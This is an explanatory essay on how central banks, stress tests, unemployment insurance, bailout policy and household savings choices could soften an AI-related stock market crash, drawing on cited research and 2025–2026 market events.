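
Many investors expect the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates whenever shares fall sharply. They call this the "Fed put", after the put option, which protects its owner against a falling price.

In *The Economics of the Fed Put*, Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen (2021) tested whether investors are right to expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates when shares fall. They found that poor share returns have predicted rate cuts since the mid-1990s. A 10 percent fall in shares predicted a cut of 0.32 percentage points at the next meeting and 1.27 points after a year, according to NBER's *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns?*.

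"The Economics of the Fed Put" examines mentions of the stock market in the records of the Federal Reserve's meetings. When policymakers mentioned the market in negative terms, interest rate cuts tended to follow. They worried mainly that households would spend less after losing wealth, and gave less weight to share prices as a forecast of the economy.

The Federal Reserve may react more strongly to a market fall in future, since Americans own more shares relative to their incomes than they did in the 1990s. But if households now cut their spending by only about 1 cent for each dollar they lose, as Jason Furman believes, policymakers have less reason to respond.

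The usual objection is that expected rescues encourage risk-taking. An investor who thinks the central bank will limit any loss may pay more for shares and borrow more to buy them, which makes the next crash worse. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found that policymakers knew about this danger, but it doesn't seem to have affected their decisions much. They also found little sign that the Federal Reserve had cut rates by more than the weaker outlook for growth justified.

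Even if every interest rate cut is the right size for the economy at the time, investors may take bigger risks because they have learned to expect cuts. Refusing to cut would punish them, but it would also put people who never owned shares out of work. If risk-taking is the problem, stricter limits on borrowing during the boom would hurt fewer people who didn't take those risks.

The pattern is also less dependable than its name suggests, because it comes from decades when inflation was mostly low. In 2022, consumer prices were rising by as much as 9 percent a year, so the Federal Reserve raised its rate from almost zero to more than 4 percent even as the S&P 500 fell 25 percent.

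### Inflation, debt and the limits of rate cuts

Late 2026 looked more like 2022 than 2020 in this respect. The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September, partly because of high energy prices (Revell, 2026, *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*). On 28 October it left the rate between 3.75 and 4 percent, though two of the 12 voters, Beth Hammack and Lisa Cook, wanted another rise (Rainey, 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*).

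On 4 December, the S&P 500 was about 7 percent below its peak. Under the old pattern, a fall of that size would point to an interest rate cut of about 0.2 percentage points at the next Fed meeting and 0.9 points within a year. Traders were instead betting on a rise, as Gioino (2026) had already noted in October in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*. The next meeting was due to end on 9 December, and Venema, Dittman and colleagues (2026), in *December Fed Meeting*, called it the biggest economic event of the week.

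The Federal Reserve could still cut interest rates by almost 4 percentage points before reaching zero if the economy weakened badly. That is less than the 5.5 points it cut between 2001 and 2003 or the roughly 5 points it cut in 2007 and 2008. The Fed might cut sooner than its critics would like, partly because its chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks productivity is growing, so the economy can expand quickly without pushing up prices.

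Warsh also plans to cut the number of rate-setting meetings from eight a year to seven in 2027 and six in 2028. This matters little in an emergency, because the committee can meet at short notice, as it did twice in March 2020. But fewer meetings could slow the response to a gradual decline like that of 2000 to 2002.

High inflation constrains emergency asset purchases less than it constrains rate cuts. In autumn 2022 the Bank of England bought £19 billion of government bonds in under three weeks to stop a wave of forced sales by pension funds, and it kept raising interest rates. It could do both because the purchases were brief and it promised to sell the bonds afterwards.

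Even large rate cuts may not restore AI share prices. If investors require a 7 percent return and lower their forecast of dividend growth from 5 to 3 percent, a share's price drops from 50 to 25 times next year's dividend. Their required return would have to fall to 5 percent to bring the price back to 50 times the dividend.

The Federal Reserve controls overnight rates, but the return investors require on shares depends more on long-term rates and on how nervous they are. Between September and December 2024, the Fed cut its rate by a full percentage point, and the yield on ten-year government bonds rose by almost as much. In the dot-com crash, shares kept falling for most of the two years after the first cut. The cuts helped keep people buying houses, which suggests that lower rates help the rest of the economy more than the companies that disappointed investors.

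Governments can spend more or cut taxes, but they already owe a lot. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that rising public debt was reducing governments' ability to respond to shocks. In the United States, federal debt held by the public was about 100 percent of GDP in 2025, up from about 35 percent in 2007.

The extra spending would add modestly to the government's interest costs. If Washington borrowed 2 percent of GDP, or $640 billion, at 5 percent interest, it would pay $32 billion more in interest each year. But if lenders lost confidence and demanded one extra percentage point of interest on debt equal to a year's GDP, the added cost would eventually reach about $320 billion a year. Investors usually buy American government bonds in a crash, as they did on the worst days of autumn 2026, but a government can't be sure of such demand after years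 of high inflation.

### What the stress tests assume

Central banks prepare for crashes by testing whether banks could survive a hypothetical one. The table compares the 2026 US test and the 2025 UK bank test with a UK exercise that also covers investment funds and other lenders.

| | US banks, 2026 | UK banks, 2025 | UK private markets, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in shares | 58% | 57% in the US, 48% in the UK | 35% in the UK |
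| Peak of the VIX | 72 | 45 | 40 |
| Inflation | Falls to 1% | Rises to 10% | Rises to 7% |
| Short-term interest rate | Falls to 0.1% | Rises to 8% | Rises to 7% |

American and British banks passed their stress tests. The American test assumed that unemployment would reach 10 percent and house prices would fall 30 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in June that all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital. Their hypothetical losses of $708 billion lowered their combined capital ratio by 1.6 percentage points, according to Global Finance's *US Banks Ace Fed’s 2026 Stress Test* (2026). In the British test, no bank fell below its minimum, according to AJ Bell's *BoE eases capital requirements for UK banks after latest stress test*.

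The share-price falls are severe enough. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* assumes that American shares fall by 58 percent, slightly more than in 2007–09, with two thirds of the fall in the first three months. Its assumption about interest rates is more questionable. The yield on ten-year government bonds drops from 4.1 to 2.3 percent, which would raise the price of a $100 bond to about $116. In early December 2026 the yield was about 5 percent, and the same bond would sell for about $93. So in the American test, banks gain on their bonds while they lose on their loans. If inflation kept rates high after a share crash, they could lose on both.

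The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes a scenario much closer to that combination, in which a disruption to world trade pushes up prices, central banks raise rates, and shares crash.

Bank stress tests miss most of the lenders that hold the riskier AI debt, because private credit funds and business development companies aren't banks. The tests capture these lenders only through the losses they cause at banks. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* is meant to fill this gap by examining how trouble in private lending could spread to the wider economy. The scenario includes a fall in AI share prices and a setback to AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

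Because it combines the two, the exercise leaves out the possibility that AI keeps improving but investors are still disappointed, as competition destroys the profits and older chips lose their value as collateral. Its results aren't due until 2027. The Bank of England is considering AI turmoil as the subject of its next exercise. Its officials also worry that AI agents used in trading could all react to a fall in the same way and make it worse.

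Good stress-test results can also encourage a regulator to relax its capital standards. After the 2025 results, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for bank capital from 14 to about 13 percent of risk-adjusted assets. A bank with £100 billion of such assets could manage with about £1 billion less of its owners' money. BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that the reduction was the first since the 2008 crisis and came with a warning about AI share prices. The Federal Reserve's 2026 results won't affect capital requirements. Those stay in place until 2027, when the Fed will run a new test with revised models.

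### Unemployment insurance and other automatic support

Some help reaches households without any new law. Workers who lose their jobs can claim unemployment insurance, and people whose incomes fall pay less tax. *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (2012), by Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl, estimates that when unemployment rises, tax and benefit systems offset about 34 percent of the lost income in the United States and 47 percent in the European Union.

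Unemployment benefits have a strong effect on spending. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel's *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (2019) used bank-account records to follow unemployed Americans. Their spending dropped by about 6 percent when they lost their jobs, changed little while they received benefits, and fell by another 12 percent when the benefits ran out. In most states, benefits run out after 26 weeks. Extra weeks start automatically where unemployment is high enough, but Congress has usually had to add more in a serious recession.

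American unemployment insurance would probably be a poor fit for an AI bust. California, where many AI companies are based, paid a maximum benefit of $450 a week in 2025, which replaces about 16 percent of a $150,000 salary. Self-employed contractors and graduates who can't find a first job usually get nothing. The benefit would replace a larger share of pay for a construction worker laid off from a data centre, whose wage is lower.

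Unemployment insurance also doesn't help retirees whose savings have shrunk, though they still receive Social Security. This isn't necessarily a flaw when the richest tenth own most of the shares, because a dollar paid to a laid-off worker raises spending more than a dollar paid to a wealthy shareholder, who would save most of it. Congress could prepare by raising the weekly benefit limits and linking the length of benefits more closely to unemployment, changes that are easier to write into law before a recession than during one.

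### Should governments rescue AI companies?

Baker thinks governments should let failing AI companies go bankrupt. Bankruptcy wipes out the shareholders, but the useful parts of the business can keep running under new owners. Baker sees no reason for the public to cover the losses of people who never meant to share their gains. Baker applies the same reasoning to ordinary savers who lose money in their 401(k)s, since they knew shares were risky and were happy to keep the profits.

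Baker would make exceptions for people who thought they had bought something safe. The government already insures bank deposits up to $250,000 and can reopen a failed bank with new managers. Retirees with annuities (contracts in which an insurer pays them a regular income) depend on state guarantee funds, many of which Baker considers far too small. He wants the federal government to make sure most of these annuities pay in full, while the insurers' shareholders lose everything.

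Baker would run large deficits to replace the lost demand and spend the money on education, health care, childcare and clean energy. He argues that this would have ended the Great Depression a decade earlier, and that the warnings of a second one in 2008 were an excuse to save the banks. Progressive Democrats in the House of Representatives have also put "no bailouts" at the top of their plans for an AI crash.

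The best argument for rescues is that they work quickly. A panic can cut off credit to healthy businesses within days. Government spending can end a slump, but it arrives too late to prevent a run on lenders. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Congress took five months to pass a large spending programme. A school that the government will build next year doesn't help a company that can't borrow to pay its staff on Friday.

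Bankruptcy can fail when nobody has money to lend, because a bankrupt company needs new loans to pay for wages and electricity while a court sorts out its debts. In 2009 private lenders wouldn't finance General Motors on the necessary scale, so the American government did. The old shareholders still lost their entire investment. If a large AI company failed in a similar panic, a temporary public loan could keep its systems running for the hospitals and businesses that use them.

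Deborah Lucas, an economist at MIT, estimated in *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019) that the American rescues of 2008 and 2009 cost about $500 billion, or 3.5 percent of GDP. Her estimate includes the value of the risk the government took, for which private investors would have demanded a much higher return. Supporters of rescues point out that the government got back more than it put into the banks, although it lost roughly $10 billion on carmakers. That comparison makes the rescues look cheaper than they were because it leaves out the value of the risk.

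The case for saving an AI developer is weaker than the case for saving a bank. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, arguing that other developers would replace any that failed. That argument works if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but less well if several fail together because they share suppliers and lenders. Even then, someone could buy their chips and models cheaply.

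Some people might want a rescue for national security reasons, to stop a foreign rival from buying advanced models or hiring the staff who built them. The government can already block a foreign takeover without paying anyone. It can't stop engineers from leaving, and a loan to their employer wouldn't guarantee that they stayed.

Baker's position is persuasive for shareholders and for most AI companies, but too strict for lenders in a panic. A central bank can lend to firms that are still worth more than they owe, against good collateral and at a high interest rate, without saving those that aren't. In practice it may have only a weekend to tell them apart, with little idea of what their data-centre loans are worth. A promise never to rescue anyone doesn't solve this, because investors know a government facing a collapse may break it. A law that made shareholders lose everything before the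 government spent any public money would be more credible and give them a reason to be careful during the boom.

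## What can households do beforehand, and does it help?

Holding cash savings is the preparation with the best evidence. In Denmark, households with savings worth at least two months' income cut their spending far less after a job loss than households with smaller savings. Retirement funds that trade by a fixed rule seem to keep many savers from selling in a fall, though they don't prevent losses. The evidence on checking prices less often is mixed. Financial education has small effects, and researchers have hardly tested them in a crash.

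### Cash reserves

In 2025, 55 percent of American adults had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses, down from 59 percent in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*. Another 15 percent could have managed by borrowing, selling assets or drawing on other savings. The remaining 30 percent couldn't have covered three months by any of these means.

The same survey found that 63 percent would pay an unexpected $400 bill entirely with cash, or with a credit card they then paid off in full. That figure understates how many could do so, because 70 percent could pay at least $500 from savings alone. Some people evidently have the money but prefer to borrow. Twelve percent couldn't pay the $400 at all.

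People with high incomes own most of the shares and are also the most likely to have a reserve. Three quarters of adults with family incomes of $100,000 or more had three months' expenses saved, compared with 21 percent of those below $25,000. For most people without a reserve, losing their job in a crash is therefore a bigger danger than losing money on shares. But a quarter of the higher-income group also lacked a reserve, and some of them presumably work in AI.

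Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?*, combined records from Denmark's largest bank with government registers to study how savings affect people who lose their jobs. Over two years, the average household cut its spending by 30 percent of the income it lost and covered about half the loss from savings. Households with savings worth at least two months' income cut spending by 11 percent of the loss, compared with 41 percent for those with smaller savings. A household that had been living on $5,000 a month would cut about $1,600 in total with the larger savings and $4,600 with the smaller.

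Savings may not explain the whole gap, because people who save may also be more careful or have steadier partners. The two estimates are also imprecise, and the difference between them does not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Workers who received large severance payments also kept their spending closer to its old level for two years, although their income afterwards fell about as much as other people's. Employers don't hand out severance pay at random either, but both comparisons suggest that a cash reserve helps.

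Andersen and colleagues counted shares and bonds as savings, along with bank deposits. In a market fall tied to AI expectations, shares could lose a third of their value around the time their owner loses a job, so two months' income in shares gives less protection than the same amount in the bank.

Danish workers can claim unemployment benefits for two years, while most American states stop paying them after 26 weeks. If a Californian family that spends $5,000 a month lost its income, $15,000 in savings would last three months. The state's maximum benefit of $450 a week in 2025, or about $1,950 a month, would reduce the monthly shortfall to about $3,050, and the savings would last about five months. The family could make the money last a little longer without much hardship, because some expenses come with having a job. Ganong and Noel (2016), in *How Does Unemployment Affect Consumer Spending?*,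 found that work-related expenses accounted for a quarter of the initial 6 percent drop in spending when people lose their jobs.

Some people who run out of cash turn to their retirement accounts. The Federal Reserve found that 9 percent of non-retired adults laid off in the previous year had cashed out retirement money, compared with 4 percent of those who weren't laid off. Fifteen percent of the laid-off group had reduced their contributions, compared with 7 percent of the others. In a crash, either step would add to their losses, because cashing out means selling at low prices and contributing less means buying less while prices are low.

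### Retirement accounts that run themselves

Target-date funds buy shares after a fall to restore their mix of shares and bonds. Relative to their size, they buy most when they hold equal amounts of each. If shares fall 35 percent and bonds stay steady, a fund with half its money in shares buys shares worth 8.75 percent of its assets before the fall. A young worker's fund with 90 percent in shares buys only about 3 percent, because it has few bonds to sell.

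The funds mostly follow the rule. Parker, Schoar and Sun studied these trades from 2008 to 2018. According to a summary by Parker and Sun, *Target date funds as asset market stabilizers* (2023), the funds made 44 percent of the predicted share trades in the same month as the price change and 83 percent by two months later. Ordinary fund investors tend to do the opposite. NBER's *Target Date Funds and Stock Market Dynamics* reports that when shares rise 10 percent in a quarter, the typical share fund takes in extra money worth about 2.5 percent of its assets.

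The rule also held in the crash of March 2020. Share funds lost 4.2 percent of their assets to withdrawals that month if target-date funds had little money in them, compared with 2.9 percent if target-date funds had a lot. Parker and Sun found that savers didn't undo the effect by leaving their target-date funds.

Restoring the original split between shares and bonds after a fall helps the saver if shares recover quickly, as they did in 2020, but leaves the saver worse off than doing nothing in a long decline. For example, a saver might start with $100,000 split equally between shares and bonds, with bond prices steady throughout. After a 35 percent fall in shares, the account is worth $82,500, and restoring the equal split means buying $8,750 of shares. If shares then regain their old peak, the saver has about $104,700, compared with $100,000 for someone who did nothing. If shares instead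 fall another 35 percent, the saver has about $68,100, compared with $71,100 for someone who did nothing.

The larger benefit of a target-date fund may be that savers leave the account alone. At Vanguard, 61 percent of retirement savers held a single target-date fund in 2025. Only 1 percent of them moved money between investments that year, compared with 13 percent of savers who chose their own funds, according to Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026). In 2020, the year of the pandemic crash, the figures were 4 and 16 percent. People who accept a default probably trade less whatever they own, so the gap probably overstates how much the fund itself reduces trading. Vanguard also sells target-date funds, so it has an interest in the comparison.

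*The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, provides better evidence that defaults change behaviour. It examines an American company that began to enrol new workers in its retirement plan automatically. Of these workers, 86 percent participated, compared with 49 percent of those hired shortly before. Most of the new workers also kept the default investment, a money-market fund that held no shares. Inertia evidently keeps people in whatever investment their employer picks, so a bad default can do lasting harm.

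Savers seem to have been just as passive when the market fall of 2026 began. The benefits administrator Alight found that in October workers moved only 0.06 percent of the 401(k) money it tracks, and that money flowed towards bonds and cash on 11 of the 22 trading days. But October ended before the first general sell-off, so this was a weak test of whether savers stay passive when the market falls sharply.

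People who are automatically enrolled in a retirement plan may still need to withdraw money. The share of Vanguard's savers who took a hardship withdrawal, which plans allow for urgent needs, rose from 2 percent in 2021 to 6 percent in 2025. Vanguard attributes the increase partly to easier rules. Half the withdrawals were for $1,900 or less, so a modest bank balance would have covered many of them.

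### Checking prices less often

In *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (1995), Benartzi and Thaler tried to explain why shares had earned so much more than bonds over the previous century. They argued that investors dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and check their investments often. Frequent checks make shares feel worse than they are, so investors demand a high return for holding them.

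Suppose someone feels a loss 2.5 times as strongly as a gain, and can take a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The bet is worth

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25

to this person, who turns it down. If the same person takes two such bets and looks only at the total, there is a quarter chance of winning $400, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200. The pair is worth

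0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = +25

so the person accepts. The bets are the same, but the second calculation lets gains cancel losses before the person feels them.

People who check their shares less often see losses less often. If shares return 7 percent a year on average with a standard deviation of 20 percent, someone who checks every day sees a loss about 49 percent of the time, compared with about 36 percent for someone who checks once a year and about 13 percent for someone who checks every ten years. Benartzi and Thaler calculated that the historical gap in returns between shares and bonds fits investors who judge their portfolios about once a year.

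In *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (2016), Francis Larson, John List and Robert Metcalfe varied how often professional traders received price information. Those who received it infrequently put 33 percent more into risky assets and made 53 percent higher profits than those who received it frequently. This is impressive because experienced traders should be the least troubled by a passing loss. But taking more risk pays only when the risky assets do well, and the result doesn't establish that ordinary savers would hold on through a crash.

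In a test closer to ordinary saving, people who looked at their returns less often didn't put noticeably more into shares. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, gave 597 American adults $325 each to invest in real funds for a year from summer 2008. They paid half to look at their returns every week and the other half to look every six months. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points between the two groups' allocations to shares.

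In a later experiment, Beshears and colleagues worked out why their result differed from earlier ones. Most laboratory studies had used a gamble that either paid 250 percent or lost everything, and with that gamble people did take more risk when they saw results less often. The effect disappeared when the researchers reduced the stakes to a gain of 25 percent or a loss of 10 percent, which is closer to how shares behave. It also disappeared when people had to wait days for the result.

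In 2010, Israel's regulator barred retirement funds from displaying returns for periods shorter than 12 months. Shaton (2017), in *The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior*, compared these funds with Israeli mutual funds, which the rule didn't cover. Trading in the retirement funds fell 30 percent relative to the mutual funds, and more money went into the riskier retirement funds. Savers could still calculate monthly returns from published figures, so the rule had removed only the prominent display.

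Shaton found that savers also reacted less to 12-month returns after the change. This suggests that they were paying less attention to their funds, rather than responding to the high 12-month returns that risky funds showed in early 2010 after shares soared in 2009.

The Israeli study probably deserves more weight than an experiment with $325 because it involved people's own retirement savings. More risk still isn't obviously good for everyone. A worker with a broad fund and 30 years to wait might gain, but someone with three AI shares might gain nothing and miss the news that one of them is in trouble.

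### Education and advice

The two best-known reviews of financial education seem to disagree about its effects. Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer (2014) combined 201 studies and found that education explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in people's financial behaviour. Tim Kaiser, Annamaria Lusardi and co-authors (2022) combined 76 randomised experiments and were much more positive, finding that education raised financial knowledge by about 0.2 standard deviations and improved behaviour by about 0.1.

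Much of the disagreement comes from how the reviews express their results. When half the people in a trial receive lessons, an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations explains about 0.25 percent of the variation in behaviour, and Fernandes and colleagues' 0.1 percent equals an improvement of about 0.06 standard deviations. If half of all people would have saved regularly anyway, the two estimates imply that lessons add roughly 3 to 5 regular savers per hundred people. The reviews do differ on how long the benefit lasts. Fernandes and colleagues found that it fades within two years, while Kaiser and colleagues found no clear sign of that.

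These trials mostly cover saving, budgeting and borrowing. Panic selling is so rare that testing whether lessons prevent it would be very hard. To detect a halving of the October 2008 rate, from 0.3 to 0.15 percent of households, a trial would need about 16,000 people in each group and a month equally bad for shares. Investors' confidence in their own knowledge can't replace that evidence, because those who called their knowledge excellent were among the most likely to sell out in the financial crisis.

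Few people take good financial advice when it is offered. Utpal Bhattacharya and co-authors (2012) worked with a large German broker that offered free, unbiased advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen clients. Only about 5 percent accepted, and they hardly followed the advice. The clients who most needed help were the least likely to accept. In America, only 9 percent of Vanguard's savers used a managed advice service when their plan had one.

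People who pay for advice may also get bad advice. Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar (2012) sent trained actors to financial advisers in the Boston area. Many advisers encouraged them to chase past returns and buy expensive funds, even when the actors presented a cheap, diversified portfolio. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found that Canadian advisers made the same mistakes with their own money, so commissions don't fully explain the bad advice. An adviser who believes in chasing winners would have given poor advice about AI shares in summer 2026.

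### When job, savings and home depend on AI

An engineer at an AI company might own $400,000 of the company's shares, $100,000 in an index fund and a $1.5 million house with a $1.2 million mortgage, for a net worth of $800,000. If the company's shares halve, the index falls 12 percent and local house prices fall 10 percent, the engineer loses $200,000 on the shares, $12,000 on the fund and $150,000 on the house. The total is $362,000, or 45 percent of net worth. With all $500,000 in the index fund instead, the loss would be $210,000, or 26 percent.

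Selling the company's shares removes only part of an employee's risk. Their salary and the value of their house still depend on the local AI boom, and over a career the salary is probably worth more than the house and shares combined. Taxes and rules on when staff may sell can also make it hard to sell the shares early.

Workers tend to buy their employer's shares after those shares have done well. Shlomo Benartzi (2001) found that at American companies with the best share returns over the previous ten years, employees put about 40 percent of the retirement contributions they controlled into company shares, compared with about 10 percent at the worst performers. The larger purchases didn't predict better returns afterwards. At the energy company Enron, about 60 percent of the money in the retirement plan was in Enron shares when the company collapsed in 2001, and thousands of workers lost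 their jobs and much of their savings within weeks.

Holding a lot of employer stock has become much rarer inside retirement plans. In 2005, 18 percent of savers at Vanguard had more than a fifth of their account in their employer's shares, and by 2025 only 2 percent did. Among the employers Alight follows, most of them large, company shares still made up 7 percent of all balances in November 2025. These figures exclude shares that companies give staff as part of their pay, which is how many AI workers come to own so much of one firm.

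If AI stalls or its profits disappoint, the engineer's job and shares would both suffer. A paralegal whose work AI might take over is most likely to lose pay if AI succeeds, so AI shares could partly make up for the lost salary. This works only if listed AI companies keep the profits, and most paralegals couldn't afford enough shares to replace their pay.

People who hold index funds may also own more shares in AI companies than they expect. Seven large technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, so a 40 percent fall in those seven would take about 13 percent off an S&P 500 fund even if every other share held steady. Buying a second fund may not help, because the same companies make up an even larger part of the Nasdaq-100 and are among the biggest holdings of most world funds. A person with all three funds would own much the same shares in each.

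### A retiree with $1 million

Retirees are more exposed to a fall than workers because they have to keep selling. A retiree with $1 million who withdraws $40,000 a year is withdrawing 4 percent. If everything is in shares and shares fall 35 percent, $650,000 remains, and the same $40,000 is 6.2 percent of it. If 60 percent is in shares and the rest is in bonds that hold their value, $790,000 remains and the rate is 5.1 percent.

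Bonds can fall along with shares, as in 2022, when a broad index of American bonds lost 13 percent. The table adds that case and a portfolio with 40 percent in shares, which is about the level Parker and Sun give for target-date funds ten years after the planned retirement date.

| Portion in shares | Withdrawal rate before | After shares fall 35% | If bonds also lose 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
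| 60% | 4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 4% | 4.7% | 5.1% |

At a steady return of 3 percent a year after inflation, the retiree's money would have lasted about 47 years without the fall. After the fall, it would last about 30 years with 60 percent in shares and 23 years with everything in shares. But shares have usually earned more than bonds, and if the all-share portfolio then earned 5 percent a year, it would last about 34 years. The retiree with only shares could end up better off, but would be much less able to withstand a second bad year.

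A higher withdrawal rate doesn't by itself mean the plan has failed. The 4 percent figure comes from the financial planner William Bengen, who looked in 1994 for a starting rate at which past American retirees' savings would have lasted at least 30 years, with withdrawals rising each year with inflation. His data included people who retired just before a crash, but not other countries, some of which had much worse markets.

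The retiree could also spend less for a while. Going back to withdrawing 4 percent would mean living on $31,600 a year with the mixed portfolio or $26,000 with only shares, plus Social Security. Someone who spends most of the $40,000 on travel can do this more easily than someone who needs it for rent.

Keeping two years of withdrawals in cash hardly changes the withdrawal rate, which would still rise to 5.9 percent with $80,000 in cash and the rest in shares. The cash does let the retiree postpone selling. If prices returned to their old peak just as the cash ran out, the retiree would still own $123,000 of shares that they would otherwise have sold for $80,000. But after March 2000, the S&P 500 took more than seven years to return to its peak.

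### What caution costs

On 5 December 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The S&P 500 closed that day at about 744, below the 777 it stood at when the dot-com crash bottomed out in October 2002. Someone who sold on the day of the speech had a few chances by April 1997 to buy back in at a discount of up to 3 percent. Anyone who wanted a bigger discount would have had to wait until early 2009, earning interest but no dividends.

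Some retirement savers made a similar choice in September 2025. InvestmentNews' *401(k) investors retreat to cash and bonds as retail traders chase equities* (2025) reported that those who traded moved mostly out of shares while the market was setting records. At the low of the autumn fall, in November 2026, the S&P 500 was only about 4 percent higher than in mid-October 2025, roughly what cash would have earned. By 4 December 2026 it was nearly 10 percent higher. Savers who moved to cash and bought back in the week of the low therefore gave up little, but few people who leave a market return at its low.

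Savers who traded in March 2026 also moved heavily into bonds and cash, according to Alight, and shares rebounded sharply the next quarter. In 2022 the average saver at Vanguard lost 15.8 percent, then gained 18.1, 13.7 and 19.3 percent over the next three years. An account with those returns would have ended 2025 about 35 percent above its level at the end of 2021, while one moved into cash at the end of 2022 would still have been slightly below its 2021 level.

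Investing too cautiously costs savers the most when they do it over a whole working life. Shaton estimates that the shift towards riskier funds in Israel would give the average 30-year-old household 10 to 20 percent more wealth at retirement. This rough calculation assumes shares keep their historical advantage, but it implies that a young saver who is too cautious gives up a similar amount.

Someone worried only about AI can stay in shares but hold less of the largest technology companies. An equal-weighted S&P 500 fund puts about 0.2 percent of its money into each company, so the seven largest technology companies make up around 1.4 percent of it, compared with a third of the ordinary index. Over 2023 and 2024, $100,000 in such a fund grew to about $129,000 before fees, while the same sum in the ordinary index grew to $158,000. The ordinary index would have to fall more than 18 percent,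 with the equal-weighted one unchanged, for the two investments to be worth the same again.
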